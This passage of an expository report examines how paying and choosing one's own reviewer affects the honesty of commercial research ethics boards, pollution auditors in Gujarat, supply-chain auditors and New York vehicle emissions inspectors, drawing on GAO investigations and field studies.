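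Private equity funds, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit, paid for much of this consolidation. The New York Times' *How private equity oversees the ethics of drug research* (2025) reports that WCG also bought 31 companies that recruit volunteers, plan studies, train investigators or do other work for drug companies. WCG now earns more from helping to run trials than from reviewing them. A sponsor that disliked a strict review could therefore withdraw this other business as well as the review fee. In a 2021 filing for a planned share sale, WCG denied having a conflict of interest but warned investors that regulators might decide the combination of services compromised its ethics decisions.

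Some owners of commercial ethics boards also have a stake in the drugs under review. In late 2019 Novo Holdings, the parent of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, invested in WCG, and two of its officials joined WCG's corporate board. WCG had reviewed 17 of Novo Nordisk's trials in the seven years before the investment, and it reviewed 46 in the six years after. This increase is only weak evidence that ownership influenced Novo Nordisk's choice of reviewer, since the company was testing its drug semaglutide for many new uses and WCG's market share was growing anyway. The increase also doesn't show how strictly WCG reviewed the trials. Paying WCG from a common fund would not remove the ownership tie, because Novo Holdings would still own part of the company that reviewed its subsidiary's drugs.

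### The argument that the conflict is structural

Lemmens and Freedman (2000), in *Ethics Review for Sale?*, argued that a commercial board's conflict of interest comes from how its business is set up, however honest its members are. The board sells reviews to companies that profit from approval, and it needs their repeat business. Ordinary safeguards, such as asking a member who owns shares in the sponsor to leave the room, cannot remove a conflict that the whole organisation has.

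Federal rules still deal mainly with individual members' conflicts of interest. They bar a member with a conflict from taking part in the review, but according to GAO they do not require boards to manage the organisation's own conflicts. Five of the six independent boards that GAO interviewed said they kept people from the business side off the review board. Some boards also forbid members to own shares in the company or restrict what members may learn about its finances. These measures do little to change the company's choices about how many staff to hire, how fast to promise an answer and which members to reappoint.

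Lemmens and Carl Elliott made the argument again in the 2006 debate by Emanuel and colleagues. Besides warning about forum shopping, they said that commercial boards advertised their speed and efficiency. Companies might in theory want a rigorous review to protect them from lawsuits, but such suits were fairly rare and cost little compared with the profit from selling a new drug sooner. They also argued that outsiders can almost never tell whether money influenced a board member. In their view, conflict-of-interest rules exist to keep people out of situations where improper influence is likely, so that nobody has to prove it afterwards.

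Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), replied that a board's tax status is a poor guide to the quality of its work. He accepted that nobody had directly compared for-profit and non-profit boards, but thought the available indicators favoured the for-profit ones. Four of the first eight organisations to earn full accreditation were for-profit boards. The FDA had sent one warning letter to a for-profit board and hundreds to boards at non-profit institutions. The best-known recent deaths of research volunteers, and the government's suspensions of research, had involved academic centres such as Johns Hopkins.

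These indicators are weaker than they look. Non-profit boards far outnumbered commercial ones, so the letter totals are hard to interpret without the number of boards or inspections. Accreditors look mainly at policies and paperwork and do not audit a board's meetings or decisions. OHRP and FDA officials told GAO that they knew of no evidence that accreditation improves quality.

Emanuel also wrongly claimed that OHRP had called on Western to re-review studies and reform the boards at academic institutions whose research it had suspended. He described this as a vote of confidence by federal regulators. *Research Ethics Boards* (Shamoo and Woeckner, 2006), a letter that the journal published three months later, reported that OHRP's director, Bernard Schwetz, told its authors that the office had never asked Western to do this for any institution and would not endorse a board in that way. Schwetz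 confirmed Emanuel's point that OHRP had never suspended a for-profit board, but added that it had never suspended a non-profit board either. OHRP regulates institutions, so its suspensions apply to them and not to their boards.

Lemmens and Elliott relied on individual cases, several of which involved companies with close ties to the board that reviewed the trials they ran. In one, the wife of a company vice president owned the board. Emanuel fairly objected that such cases are not evidence against the large commercial boards, which have no such family ties. But another case involved Western. *Bloomberg Markets* had reported that Western once reversed a decision on a study for Johns Hopkins after pressure from the sponsor, using a panel made up mostly of alternate members. If the report is accurate, this is the closest the exchange comes to a documented case of a board catering to a sponsor.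 The reversal might still have been right on its merits, and one decision is weak evidence about a board that reviewed so many studies.

### Do hospital boards have less of a conflict?

Members of hospital and university boards judge their own colleagues' research, and their employers gain money, prestige and early access to new drugs when a trial goes ahead. Emanuel argued that this gave academic boards worse conflicts of interest than commercial boards, especially since many academic boards had started charging drug companies similar fees. Lemmens and Elliott agreed that academic boards had many of the same problems, but did not think this excused a system with a built-in conflict of interest.

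A survey by Campbell and colleagues (2015), which GAO cites, supports the concern about individual members. Among members of academic boards who had a conflict of interest, 20 percent did not always disclose it, 32 percent did not always leave the room for the discussion, and 25 percent had voted on a study in which they had a conflict. In a similar survey ten years earlier, 45 percent did not always disclose their conflicts. No comparable figures exist for commercial boards, whose members may have fewer ties to the researchers but work for a company that depends on the sponsors.

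Hospitals and commercial boards also have different incentives. A trial may bring a hospital much more money than a review brings a commercial board, so a hospital may lose more from a single refusal. But that money goes to the hospital, not to its ethics board, whose members are usually volunteers. A university researcher can rarely choose a different board, although a drug company can take its trial to a different hospital. Sponsors therefore still put pressure on hospital boards, but less directly.

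Both sides of the 2006 debate favoured arrangements in which sponsors would not choose their reviewers. Emanuel and two colleagues had proposed replacing the existing boards with regional ethics organisations. Lemmens and Elliott pointed to the Swiss canton of Basel, where one man had been both director of a company running trials and local director of the commercial board that approved them. After the scandal, the authorities approved no commercial boards and gave each approved board exclusive jurisdiction, so that nobody could choose a lenient one. The Swiss Supreme Court upheld the new rules.

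### An invented gel and three boards

In 2007 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives began to investigate ethics boards because Copernicus, a commercial board that later became part of WCG, had let a study of the antibiotic Ketek continue without examining reports of fraud. Copernicus's chief executive admitted at a 2008 hearing that the board had not told the FDA about 83 notices it received of departures from the research plan, according to The New York Times. The subcommittee asked GAO to investigate undercover whether boards were approving studies without proper scrutiny and whether researchers were shopping for quick and cheap approvals.

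*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes the investigators' undercover work between January 2008 and March 2009. They invented Adhesiabloc, a gel for women recovering from surgery, and used information from the internet to write a plan for testing it. The gel matched several of the FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk. The company behind it was fictitious, with only a mailbox for an address, and so was the lead researcher, who had a false CV and a forged medical licence. The plan was vague in places and mentioned animal tests that had never happened.

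The investigators searched online for independent boards and chose three whose initial paperwork seemed easier than other boards' paperwork. They dealt with all three by e-mail or fax.

| Board | Decision | What it asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Coast IRB | Approved by seven votes to none | Simpler wording in the consent form |
| Second board | Staff refused to send the plan to the board | Results of the animal tests, sterility of the product |
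| Third board | Rejected unanimously | Who made the gel, where the surgery would happen, how the surgeon would record the incisions |

Staff at the second board later called the plan "junk", and a member of the third, who said he had 15 years' experience there, called it the riskiest he had seen. Coast described the gel in its minutes as "probably very safe". The investigators had told Coast that the FDA had already cleared it for sale, and nobody at Coast checked the FDA's public database, which contained no such clearance. Nobody asked to see the animal tests either. None of the three boards questioned the researcher's CV or licence, so even the two that refused the study did not detect the fraud. They refused it because it looked dangerous and badly planned.

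The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the transcript of the hearing on 26 March 2009, gives more detail. The plan called for surgeons to pour a litre of the gel into a patient's abdomen. Only 2.5 percent of the gel was an ingredient that Coast's lead reviewer recognised as safe, and Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, could not tell members of Congress what was in the rest. The subcommittee's chairman, Bart Stupak, said the investigators had based the plan on a real study of a product that the FDA withdrew after deaths and infections. The chair of Coast's board voted for approval without reading the whole plan. She relied on the lead reviewer, who had told colleagues that a lack of FDA clearance would not change his recommendation.

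Coast's reviewers did not obviously lack qualifications. Dueber said the board included five doctors, and that the lead reviewer was an obstetrician-gynaecologist who also chaired the ethics board at his local hospital. But the company also advertised its speed. It had sent potential clients a coupon for a free review, inviting them to "coast through" their next study, along with praise from a customer who called Coast the quickest board they had worked with.

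Dueber told Congress that Coast had followed the FDA's rules and that its own government had "hoodwinked" it. He told BioWorld that boards had no duty to check applicants' credentials and that the trial had seemed low-risk. The defence about credentials is reasonable, since the other boards had not checked them either, but it doesn't explain why Coast's reviewers asked so few questions about the gel. When the subcommittee wrote to Coast, months after the study had been approved, Coast's staff needed only a few hours to discover that it was a sham.

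The FDA might have caught the study even after Coast approved it. Joanne Less, an FDA official, told the hearing that a real company with such a risky device should also have applied to the agency before starting. The investigators avoided that step by falsely claiming FDA clearance. A dishonest company could have done the same and started the trial on Coast's approval alone, at least until someone noticed.

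On 14 April 2009 the FDA sent Coast a warning letter. The company agreed to review no new studies under the FDA's rules and to let no new volunteers join existing ones. Later that month it announced that it would close once other boards had taken over its work, as Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reported. This supports the argument that reputation disciplines reviewers, because exposure led the company to close its business within weeks. But it took an undercover operation to expose Coast, and a board that doesn't expect one has less reason to be careful.

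### A bogus board finds a customer

The investigators also set up their own ethics board, with a website, a mailbox and a three-legged dog named Trooper as its president. They registered it with the health department online. In the same operation, department staff failed to notice invented names, including April Phuls, Timothy Wittless and the town of Chetesville, Arizona. Officials later said that three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 related applications a month, and that they did not check whether the information was true.

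Advertisements for the board promised "Fast Approval!" and mentioned its registration with the department. One real company submitted a plan for a trial involving invasive surgery, which it wanted to extend to another of its clinics. Five other companies made enquiries. The investigators told the company they could not do the review and destroyed its documents. When asked, the company's research coordinator said it had picked this board for its low price and quick turnaround.

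This less well-known half of the investigation is better evidence of how companies choose boards. At least one company was ready to entrust a surgical trial to a board it knew almost nothing about. The coordinator did not say the company wanted a lenient board. But a client who chooses on price and speed will not reward a board for finding problems, and a board that competes for such clients has a reason to spend less time on each study.

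The department responded by stating on its website that registration was no sign that a board was competent. New rules that took effect in July 2009 required more boards to register, but registration was still not a test of quality.

### What a test of three boards can show

Three boards, one of which approved the gel, are too few to estimate what share of commercial boards would have approved it. Even if the investigators had chosen the three at random, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 1 percent to 91 percent. They did not choose at random, and boards with light paperwork may also be more lenient. Kutz told the hearing that he could not say whether the successful deceptions were isolated cases. Adil Shamoo, who co-wrote the letter about Emanuel's claim, told The Scientist that a million volunteers would be at risk if 10 percent of boards were bad, but the 10 percent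 was an assumption.

The test also included no hospital or university boards, which might have approved the gel too, so it cannot show that commercial boards are more lenient. The two refusals count against the simplest worry, that a board paid by its clients will approve anything. Kutz told the hearing that the other boards had charged for their reviews but that Coast, which approved the gel, never charged. Unlike a rating agency that earned most of its fee only if it issued the rating, these boards could refuse and still collect a fee.

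It is also unclear whether Coast was catering to its client. The fictitious company was unknown, had no record of past business and had probably used a free coupon. If Coast's reviewers were lenient only towards valuable clients, they should have been fairly strict with this one. Their approval looks more like carelessness, perhaps because Coast had built its business on speed. Competition for clients could have encouraged that carelessness, but a test with an unknown client cannot show how a board would treat a valuable one.

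The result is much better evidence about shopping for a board, because a company with a dangerous study obtained a valid approval even though two of the three boards it tried refused. No rule required the investigators to tell Coast about the other two boards, and a real company would not have had to either.

### The disclosure rule that the FDA withdrew

The FDA had considered such a rule seven years before the hearing. The health department's inspector general had recommended one in 1998, after hearing of a few cases in which sponsors or investigators unhappy with one board moved to another without telling it about the first. In March 2002 the FDA asked for comments on whether sponsors and investigators should have to disclose earlier reviews. It also asked how common board shopping was, who should disclose the reviews, and whether the rule should cover approvals as well as refusals.

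The FDA withdrew the plan in January 2006. Many commenters said that shopping was rare or not worth regulating. They also pointed out that a sponsor may have good reasons to change boards, such as delay or a board's lack of expertise. The agency concluded that the evidence did not justify a rule.

The comments were a poor way to find out how common shopping was. The first board sees only that a sponsor has withdrawn a study, which could happen for many reasons, and the second sees what looks like a new application. Sponsors know the most about shopping but have little reason to report it. Government records don't help much either. According to GAO, the form that investigators complete before a drug trial names the board that reviewed and approved it, but GAO mentions no equivalent record of refusals. Outsiders also have trouble getting the boards' names. The New York Times found that the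 names of Novo Nordisk's boards had been removed from a public federal database as confidential business information, and had to request records under the Freedom of Information Act.

A rule requiring sponsors to disclose earlier reviews would not have stopped the invented company, which could have lied about them as easily as it lied about FDA clearance. A real drug company would have more to lose from lying to a regulator. The rule would also miss a sponsor that applied to several boards at once, unless it covered pending applications. But even a partial record of refusals would have shown how often boards disagree and how often sponsors apply to another board after a refusal, which nobody knows today.

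Consolidation may have made open shopping less common since then, because a sponsor that wants a commercial board now chooses mostly between WCG and Advarra and can try fewer boards than in 2002. But with only one large rival, each company knows where a dissatisfied client would go.

### What inspectors look at

The FDA inspects ethics boards more often than OHRP does, but OHRP examines more studies per inspection. An FDA inspector reads up to three research plans, up to a year of meeting minutes, the membership list and the written procedures, and interviews staff and members. OHRP sends a team of eight to ten, who read the files of 30 to 50 studies and sit in on one or two meetings. Between 2010 and 2021, the FDA completed an average of 133 inspections a year, while OHRP completed about seven.

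GAO found that 4 percent of the FDA's inspections led to the most serious finding, in which the agency takes or recommends formal action. The figure was 7 percent for independent boards and 10 percent for private boards, which are attached to businesses or foundations that do not provide medical care. This is the only official comparison between commercial boards and others, and it conflicts with Emanuel's impression that commercial boards had a better record with regulators.

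The difference is weak evidence. There are so few independent boards that a handful of bad inspections could produce it. The FDA also chooses which boards to inspect partly because of past problems and complaints, so the inspected boards are not a random sample. Most importantly, the inspections test whether a board follows procedure, not whether it makes good decisions. The most common serious problems were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, and a board with these problems could still have reviewed studies carefully.

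OHRP inspected boards more closely and found more problems. In about half of its routine inspections, it found that a board had broken the rules, for example by approving consent forms that did not explain the risks well enough. But it completed only 29 routine inspections in twelve years, none of an independent board. Its officials were unsure of their authority over such boards until 2018. They completed their first routine inspection of one in 2022 and found violations there too.

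The FDA also inspected commercial boards less often than their workload warranted. It found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulated but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it selected for inspection in 2023 and 2024. According to GAO, the FDA now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years.

Neither agency had examined whether boards protect volunteers. GAO found no validated measure of this, and the boards it interviewed mostly tracked the number of reviews, the time they took, customer satisfaction and compliance with rules. A board's effect is hard to measure because sponsors, investigators and hospitals also affect what happens to a volunteer. The inspector general asked for better measures in 1998, and a presidential commission did so again in 2011. In 2023 GAO recommended that the agencies bring experts together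 to find such measures, and suggested options such as audits by other boards and reviews of mock research plans. By June 2024 the agencies had held meetings and collected advice, but GAO still listed all four of its recommendations as open or only partly addressed.

### Interviews, and boards that declined them

Without such measures, concern about private equity has grown. In July 2026 the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures published a policy brief, *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, which calls for national performance standards and more money for oversight. It quotes GAO as saying that an emphasis on speed and profit may make boards with private equity investment less focused on potential harms to volunteers.

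GAO's report presents this as a concern raised in interviews, not as its own finding. It attributes the concern to one outside organisation and to "most" of the 11 experts, meaning six or more. Some interviewees also saw benefits, including better-trained staff and more resources. The brief takes its description of federal oversight as piecemeal and limited from The New York Times, and its market share figures from GAO. It also cites research that ethics boards review studies inconsistently. Shopping for a board works better when boards disagree, but the brief makes the point about boards in general. None of these sources measures whether boards with private equity owners approve worse studies.

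Former employees offer more direct evidence. John Ennever, a former executive at Western, told The New York Times that the private equity firm that bought it in 2012 laid off 30 percent of the staff and replaced outside board members with employees. He thought the cost cutting made reviews less rigorous. Four former employees of Advarra described pressure to process consent forms faster, and three said the company set quotas. Advarra denied having quotas or paying bonuses for speed, and said it recommended changes to the great majority of the plans it reviewed.

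These accounts are believable, but former employees may have grievances, and the accounts include no comparison with hospital boards. Processing a consent form also differs from voting on whether a trial should go ahead. In the newspaper's most serious example, Advarra approved a drug trial in which researchers did not tell 274 volunteers that they had a genetic risk of brain injury. Two of them died, and more than 100 others had bleeding or swelling in the brain. Advarra replied that ethics boards outside the United States had approved the same plan. If so, the case may show a weakness of ethics review in general more than the effect of a sponsor's fee.

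The best interview research contains little about the large commercial boards, because they declined to be studied. Robert Klitzman, a psychiatrist and bioethicist at Columbia University, interviewed 46 chairs, members and administrators of ethics boards at universities and other research institutions for the project behind his book *The Ethics Police?*. The commercial boards may have wanted to protect their clients' secrets, so their refusal is not a sign of lax standards. But it means that researchers know much more about how university boards reach decisions than about how commercial boards do. GAO persuaded six independent boards to describe their practices, though it relied largely on what the boards reported and warned that the sample might not be typical.

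### Incentive and leniency

There are strong reasons to think commercial boards have an incentive to be lenient. Sponsors choose and pay them, can switch boards without telling the new one why, and sometimes share an owner with them. The evidence that this incentive has changed the boards' decisions is much weaker than the evidence that it has affected credit ratings. Nobody has given the same research plans to commercial and hospital boards and compared the results.

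The evidence fits different conclusions. Commercial boards might be more lenient on average, or about as strict as hospital boards but faster because they have full-time staff. They might also differ so much that an average means little, which would fit the three responses to the gel. Coast shows that a commercial board that had reviewed thousands of trials could be dangerously careless, and the fact that the bogus board attracted a customer suggests that some sponsors did not mind. Neither case shows how common such carelessness or indifference was, and both predate most of the consolidation.

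Submitting mock research plans to both hospital and commercial boards would be the most direct way to find out whether commercial boards approve flawed plans more often. Suppose hospital boards approve a seriously flawed plan 10 percent of the time and commercial boards 30 percent. A study would need about 60 reviews from each kind of board to have a good chance of detecting the difference. GAO estimated that only about 19 organisations were still running independent boards at the time of its study, so researchers would have to send many plans to different panels at the same few companies. They would also need to vary how valuable the client appeared to be. If panels approved a flawed plan more often when it came from a large sponsor, that would be evidence that they catered to valuable clients, which the 2009 test could not provide.

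## Pollution audits and vehicle inspections: tests against measured facts

Pollution reports are much easier to check than credit ratings or ethics approvals. If an auditor reports that a factory chimney emits 140 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of gas, someone else can sample the same chimney a few days later.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India. The experiment tested whether auditors would report more honestly if the plants they audited no longer chose or paid them, and if someone repeated some of their measurements.

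### How Gujarat's plants bought their audits

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, which thought government inspections were not working, introduced a yearly audit for plants likely to pollute heavily. A certified private firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gas, and sent its report to both the plant and the regulator. The plant chose the firm and paid it. It could not easily hide a bad report, but it could fail to submit any audit, and about 30 percent of the plants in the study did so each year. (Some had closed or said the rule did not apply to them.)

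Under the system's rules, an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The three-year limit did not help much, probably because a plant that had to change auditors could still choose the next one.

Audit prices suggested that many auditors were not taking measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable.

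### The design

The researchers studied all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, that they judged eligible for an audit. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

Each treated plant had to use an auditor that the researchers picked at random from the certified firms that volunteered. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to pay for real measurements and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants back-checked a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not when one would happen.

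In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. They scored each reading as follows:

score = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

If an auditor reported 140, the back-check found 200 and the standard deviation was 100, the score would be −0.6. The researchers averaged each auditor's scores across pollutants, giving air and water equal weight. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000. An auditor who reported one pollutant too high and another too low could still get a good average score, but that would be hard to arrange deliberately without knowing what the back-check would find.

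Near the end of the second year, the same colleges made unannounced back-checks at a sample of control plants. The researchers used the results only to measure how accurate the old system was, and did not pass them to the regulator or use them to reward the auditors.

### False reports of compliance

Under the old system, auditors reported far more readings within the legal limit than the back-checks found. The table combines all the pollutants in the study.

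| | Control plants | Treated plants |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Back-check readings within the limit | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| False reports of compliance | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23.4 percentage points, or about four fifths. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 16 to 31 points. Plants that submitted no audit could have distorted this comparison, but the reduction was still 19 points after Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of plants that were missing.

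The false readings clustered just below the limit. For dust, the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors of control plants put 73 percent of their readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit. Only 19 percent of the back-checks fell in that range. Another 59 percent of the back-checks were above the limit, compared with 7 percent of the auditors' readings. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. An auditor bribed to protect a dirty plant has no reason to make a clean one look worse, so some of these auditors were probably writing down a safe number without measuring anything.

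Vehicle tests show a similar pattern. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that the number of emissions results dropped sharply at the legal threshold. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

In Gujarat, the new system reduced the clustering but did not end it. Auditors of treated plants still reported 39 percent of their dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

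Advance notice can explain little of the difference in accuracy between audits of control and treated plants. Plants in both groups knew when the auditor was coming, so a control plant might have turned on its filters for the day and misled an honest auditor. But treated plants could have done the same, and their auditors' readings were much closer to the back-checks.

Better auditors might also have volunteered for the new system. Duflo and colleagues could test this because some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a treated plant than at a control plant. The within-firm difference in the size of auditors' errors was in the same direction but less certain (p = 0.12). Dishonesty in this market apparently depended more on the terms of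 the job than on the firm.

### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Plants in the treatment group emitted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.41. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of this size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. On that measure, plants whose waste water received no further treatment averaged 191 milligrams per litre, and the limit was 30.

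The evidence that pollution fell is weaker than the evidence on false reports. It depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 and was only just significant. They argue that the high readings were real, since those plants had records of violations and other samples from them were also dirty. The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and the small reduction in air pollution could easily be chance.

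The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 points, which was not significant. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and many were probably still above the limit afterwards. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of its responses to readings over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of its responses to readings up to 1.5 times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. If the regulator had rarely punished anyone, the same reform might have produced accurate reports without changing pollution.

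A parallel experiment increased government inspections instead. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the project's funder, gives preliminary results. Retired officials raised the number of inspections from about two to four per plant per year. The regulator cited more plants for violations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The estimates are too imprecise to show that better audits work better than more inspections, but they suggest that extra inspections alone do not reliably reduce pollution.

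Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new audits cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive, partly because they counted only the cost of buying pollution-control equipment, not of running it.

### What a good reputation was worth

Some auditors in the old system were accurate, even though plants could easily find a more lenient one. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines how these auditors stayed in business. The researchers could measure accuracy for 17 of the 45 audit firms. Fifteen reported too little pollution on average, though the error was statistically significant for only seven. The worst firm's reports were too low by 1.5 standard deviations, and the best firm's showed no bias.

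More accurate auditors seemed to earn more. A rise in accuracy from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a fee about 12 percent higher, but with so few firms this could be chance. For the plants that used these auditors, the same rise was associated with about 22 percent fewer costly penalties, such as closure orders or compulsory new equipment. This held after the researchers allowed for how much pollution the regulator had found at each plant before the study. The penalty result is statistically stronger than the fee result, although its standard errors do not account for the auditors' accuracy being an estimate.

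Duflo and colleagues think that relatively clean plants hired accurate auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide. The head of the regulator told them that it knew which auditors were good. An auditor could therefore profit from a reputation for honesty with the regulator or for leniency with the plants. Sangiorgi and Spatt similarly suggested that a rating agency has two audiences to please. In Gujarat, reputation kept a few honest firms in business because clean plants could reward them. It did not make auditing honest overall, since dirty plants could hire other auditors.

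Reputation may also have a drawback. If a regulator is more lenient with a trusted auditor's clients regardless of how much they pollute, heavily polluting plants will eventually want that auditor too. The study can't rule this out.

### Which part of the package worked

The experiment's main limit is that treated plants received all the changes together. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they argue that some would do little alone.

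If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, an auditor would win work by being lenient. Random assignment removes that incentive, but an auditor whose fee does not cover the cost of measurement may still invent the readings. Even a well-paid, assigned auditor can take a bribe, and without back-checks is unlikely to get caught. Back-checks may not be enough if plants prefer lenient auditors and the penalty for a false report is small.

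Only the bonus began at a different time, at the start of the second year. Reported pollution at treated plants had been falling during the first year, probably because the plants were becoming cleaner. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to control plants, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.44. Plants are unlikely to have become dirtier just then, so auditors had probably become more honest.

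However, other things changed at about the same time. The researchers allocated auditors to plants again, and more firms took part. The researchers also showed each auditor how its first-year readings had scored, to explain the bonus. An auditor who learns that its readings have been checked for accuracy may become more careful even without a bonus. The researchers also did no back-checks of control plants in the first year, so the jump shows that auditors reported more pollution but is not direct evidence that they became more accurate.

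Treated plants' auditors reported more pollution from the first season, so the package had an effect before the bonus existed. Random assignment, the central pool and back-checks all began together, so their effects can't be separated by timing.

The risk of exposure through back-checks may improve auditors' honesty even when nothing else changes, though Duflo and colleagues call the evidence tentative. Late in the second year, the colleges started back-checking control plants, which still chose and paid their auditors. Audit firms that had recently had a client checked then became more accurate at control plants.

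Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the more honest reports. A firm that worked under both systems had the extra income whichever plant it was auditing, but it reported more honestly at the treated plants. Doing the work properly also cost an estimated 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. But higher pay may have made back-checks more effective, because an auditor had more to lose if the researchers or the regulator stopped giving it work.

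The experiment only partly tested the central pool. The researchers funded it with money they had raised, so treated plants did not pay for their audits. A permanent pool would probably need a levy on the plants, and the study did not show whether they would accept one or what would happen if they could lobby over its size.

### What happened next, and where else it might work

3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the experiment, reports that Gujarat's regulator changed its rules on 23 January 2015 to assign auditors to plants at random and have their work double-checked. The researchers had also recommended changing how auditors are paid, but 3ie does not mention a central pool or a bonus in the new rules. It also does not say how accurate audits have been since, so the reform does not show that the experiment's results lasted. It does show that a regulator was willing to take the choice of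 auditor away from the plants, which the SEC never did for credit ratings.

Two years may have been too short for auditors to find ways around the new system. Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges doing the back-checks could eventually start colluding with the auditors. If that happened, someone would have to check the colleges too.

The result should apply best where a second reviewer can cheaply repeat the first one's measurement. A second ethics board can read the same research plan, but if it disagrees with the first, nobody knows which was right. Paying boards for agreeing with a second board might teach them to guess what it would say. The SEC had a similar worry about comparing rating agencies with one another.

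Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms that could do much the same job, and more of them volunteered than the experiment needed. Random assignment is less useful if only two firms have the necessary skills, or if a new reviewer needs months to understand the client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in financial auditing, where learning a company's accounts is expensive, each assignment might need to last longer than a year.

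Finally, the old system was extremely corrupt. The same reform would remove fewer false reports where reviewers are already fairly honest. The experiment is strong evidence that this package can repair a corrupt audit market, but it doesn't show how corrupt other markets are.

### Who pays the auditor of a foreign supplier

Many companies that buy clothes or electronics from foreign factories send private auditors to check conditions there. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 of these audits at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did.

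All the audits came from one large auditing company, so differences between auditing companies cannot explain the result. The result is therefore useful evidence on the effect of payment, which the Gujarat experiment could not separate from the effect of choice. But nobody assigned the payer at random. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may be better run, or may have more control over which auditor comes and when. Nobody repeated the audits, so a low count of violations might mean a lenient auditor or a good factory.

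Short and colleagues also found that audit teams reported fewer violations when one of their members had visited the factory before. They suggest that returning auditors tend to look at the same things again and may become friendly with the managers. This is an argument against the longer assignments that Duflo and colleagues suggest for complicated clients. A regulator could perhaps keep the same firm for several years but have it send different auditors.

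Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* summarises a wider review by Short and Toffel. It lists five conditions under which monitors tend to be more lenient: direct payment by the monitored company, a long relationship with it, the chance to sell it other services, more competition, and poor training. These are not five new pieces of evidence, because Short and colleagues had already cited the Gujarat experiment as evidence on payment and a study of New York vehicle inspections as evidence on competition.

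### Competition among vehicle inspectors

Drivers in New York State can have their cars' emissions tested at any of thousands of private garages and dealers. Because the state fixes the price of the test, stations can't compete by charging less, but they can attract drivers by passing their cars and then earn far more from servicing and repairs than from the test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers were 11 percent less likely to return to a station the next year if it had failed their car.

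They analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. After adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood, they found that each additional station within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.089 percentage points. Because only 7 percent of cars failed, each additional station removed a little over 1 percent of the failures. This comes to about 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

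No one retested these cars, so the study infers leniency from pass rates. Stations also choose where to open, and Bennett and colleagues accept that their results do not prove that competition caused the leniency. They looked for evidence that would distinguish leniency from other explanations.

One comes from stations that test only their owner's vehicles, such as a city's or a power company's fleet. These stations have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when there were more stations nearby. The rates fell, which may mean that fleets in crowded areas differ in ways the study did not measure.

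The design of the test provides more evidence. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes, but this also resets some of the computer's self-checks, which take time to run again. The test allowed two unfinished checks for cars built up to 2000 and only one for newer cars, so cheating was easier on the older ones. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points for the older cars and hardly at all for the newer ones. Differences between neighbourhoods that had nothing to do with cheating would not obviously produce that pattern.

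New stations responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones, perhaps because they had no regular customers yet. But new stations with no rivals nearby were stricter than average.

A station has a reason to be lenient, even though it has thousands of clients and the 1/n condition might seem to predict honesty. Nearly all of those clients want the same favour, and a station known to be strict could lose many of them. The risk of exposure was also low. In 2010 the state inspected every station at least once but revoked or suspended only 175 licences, about 1.5 percent.

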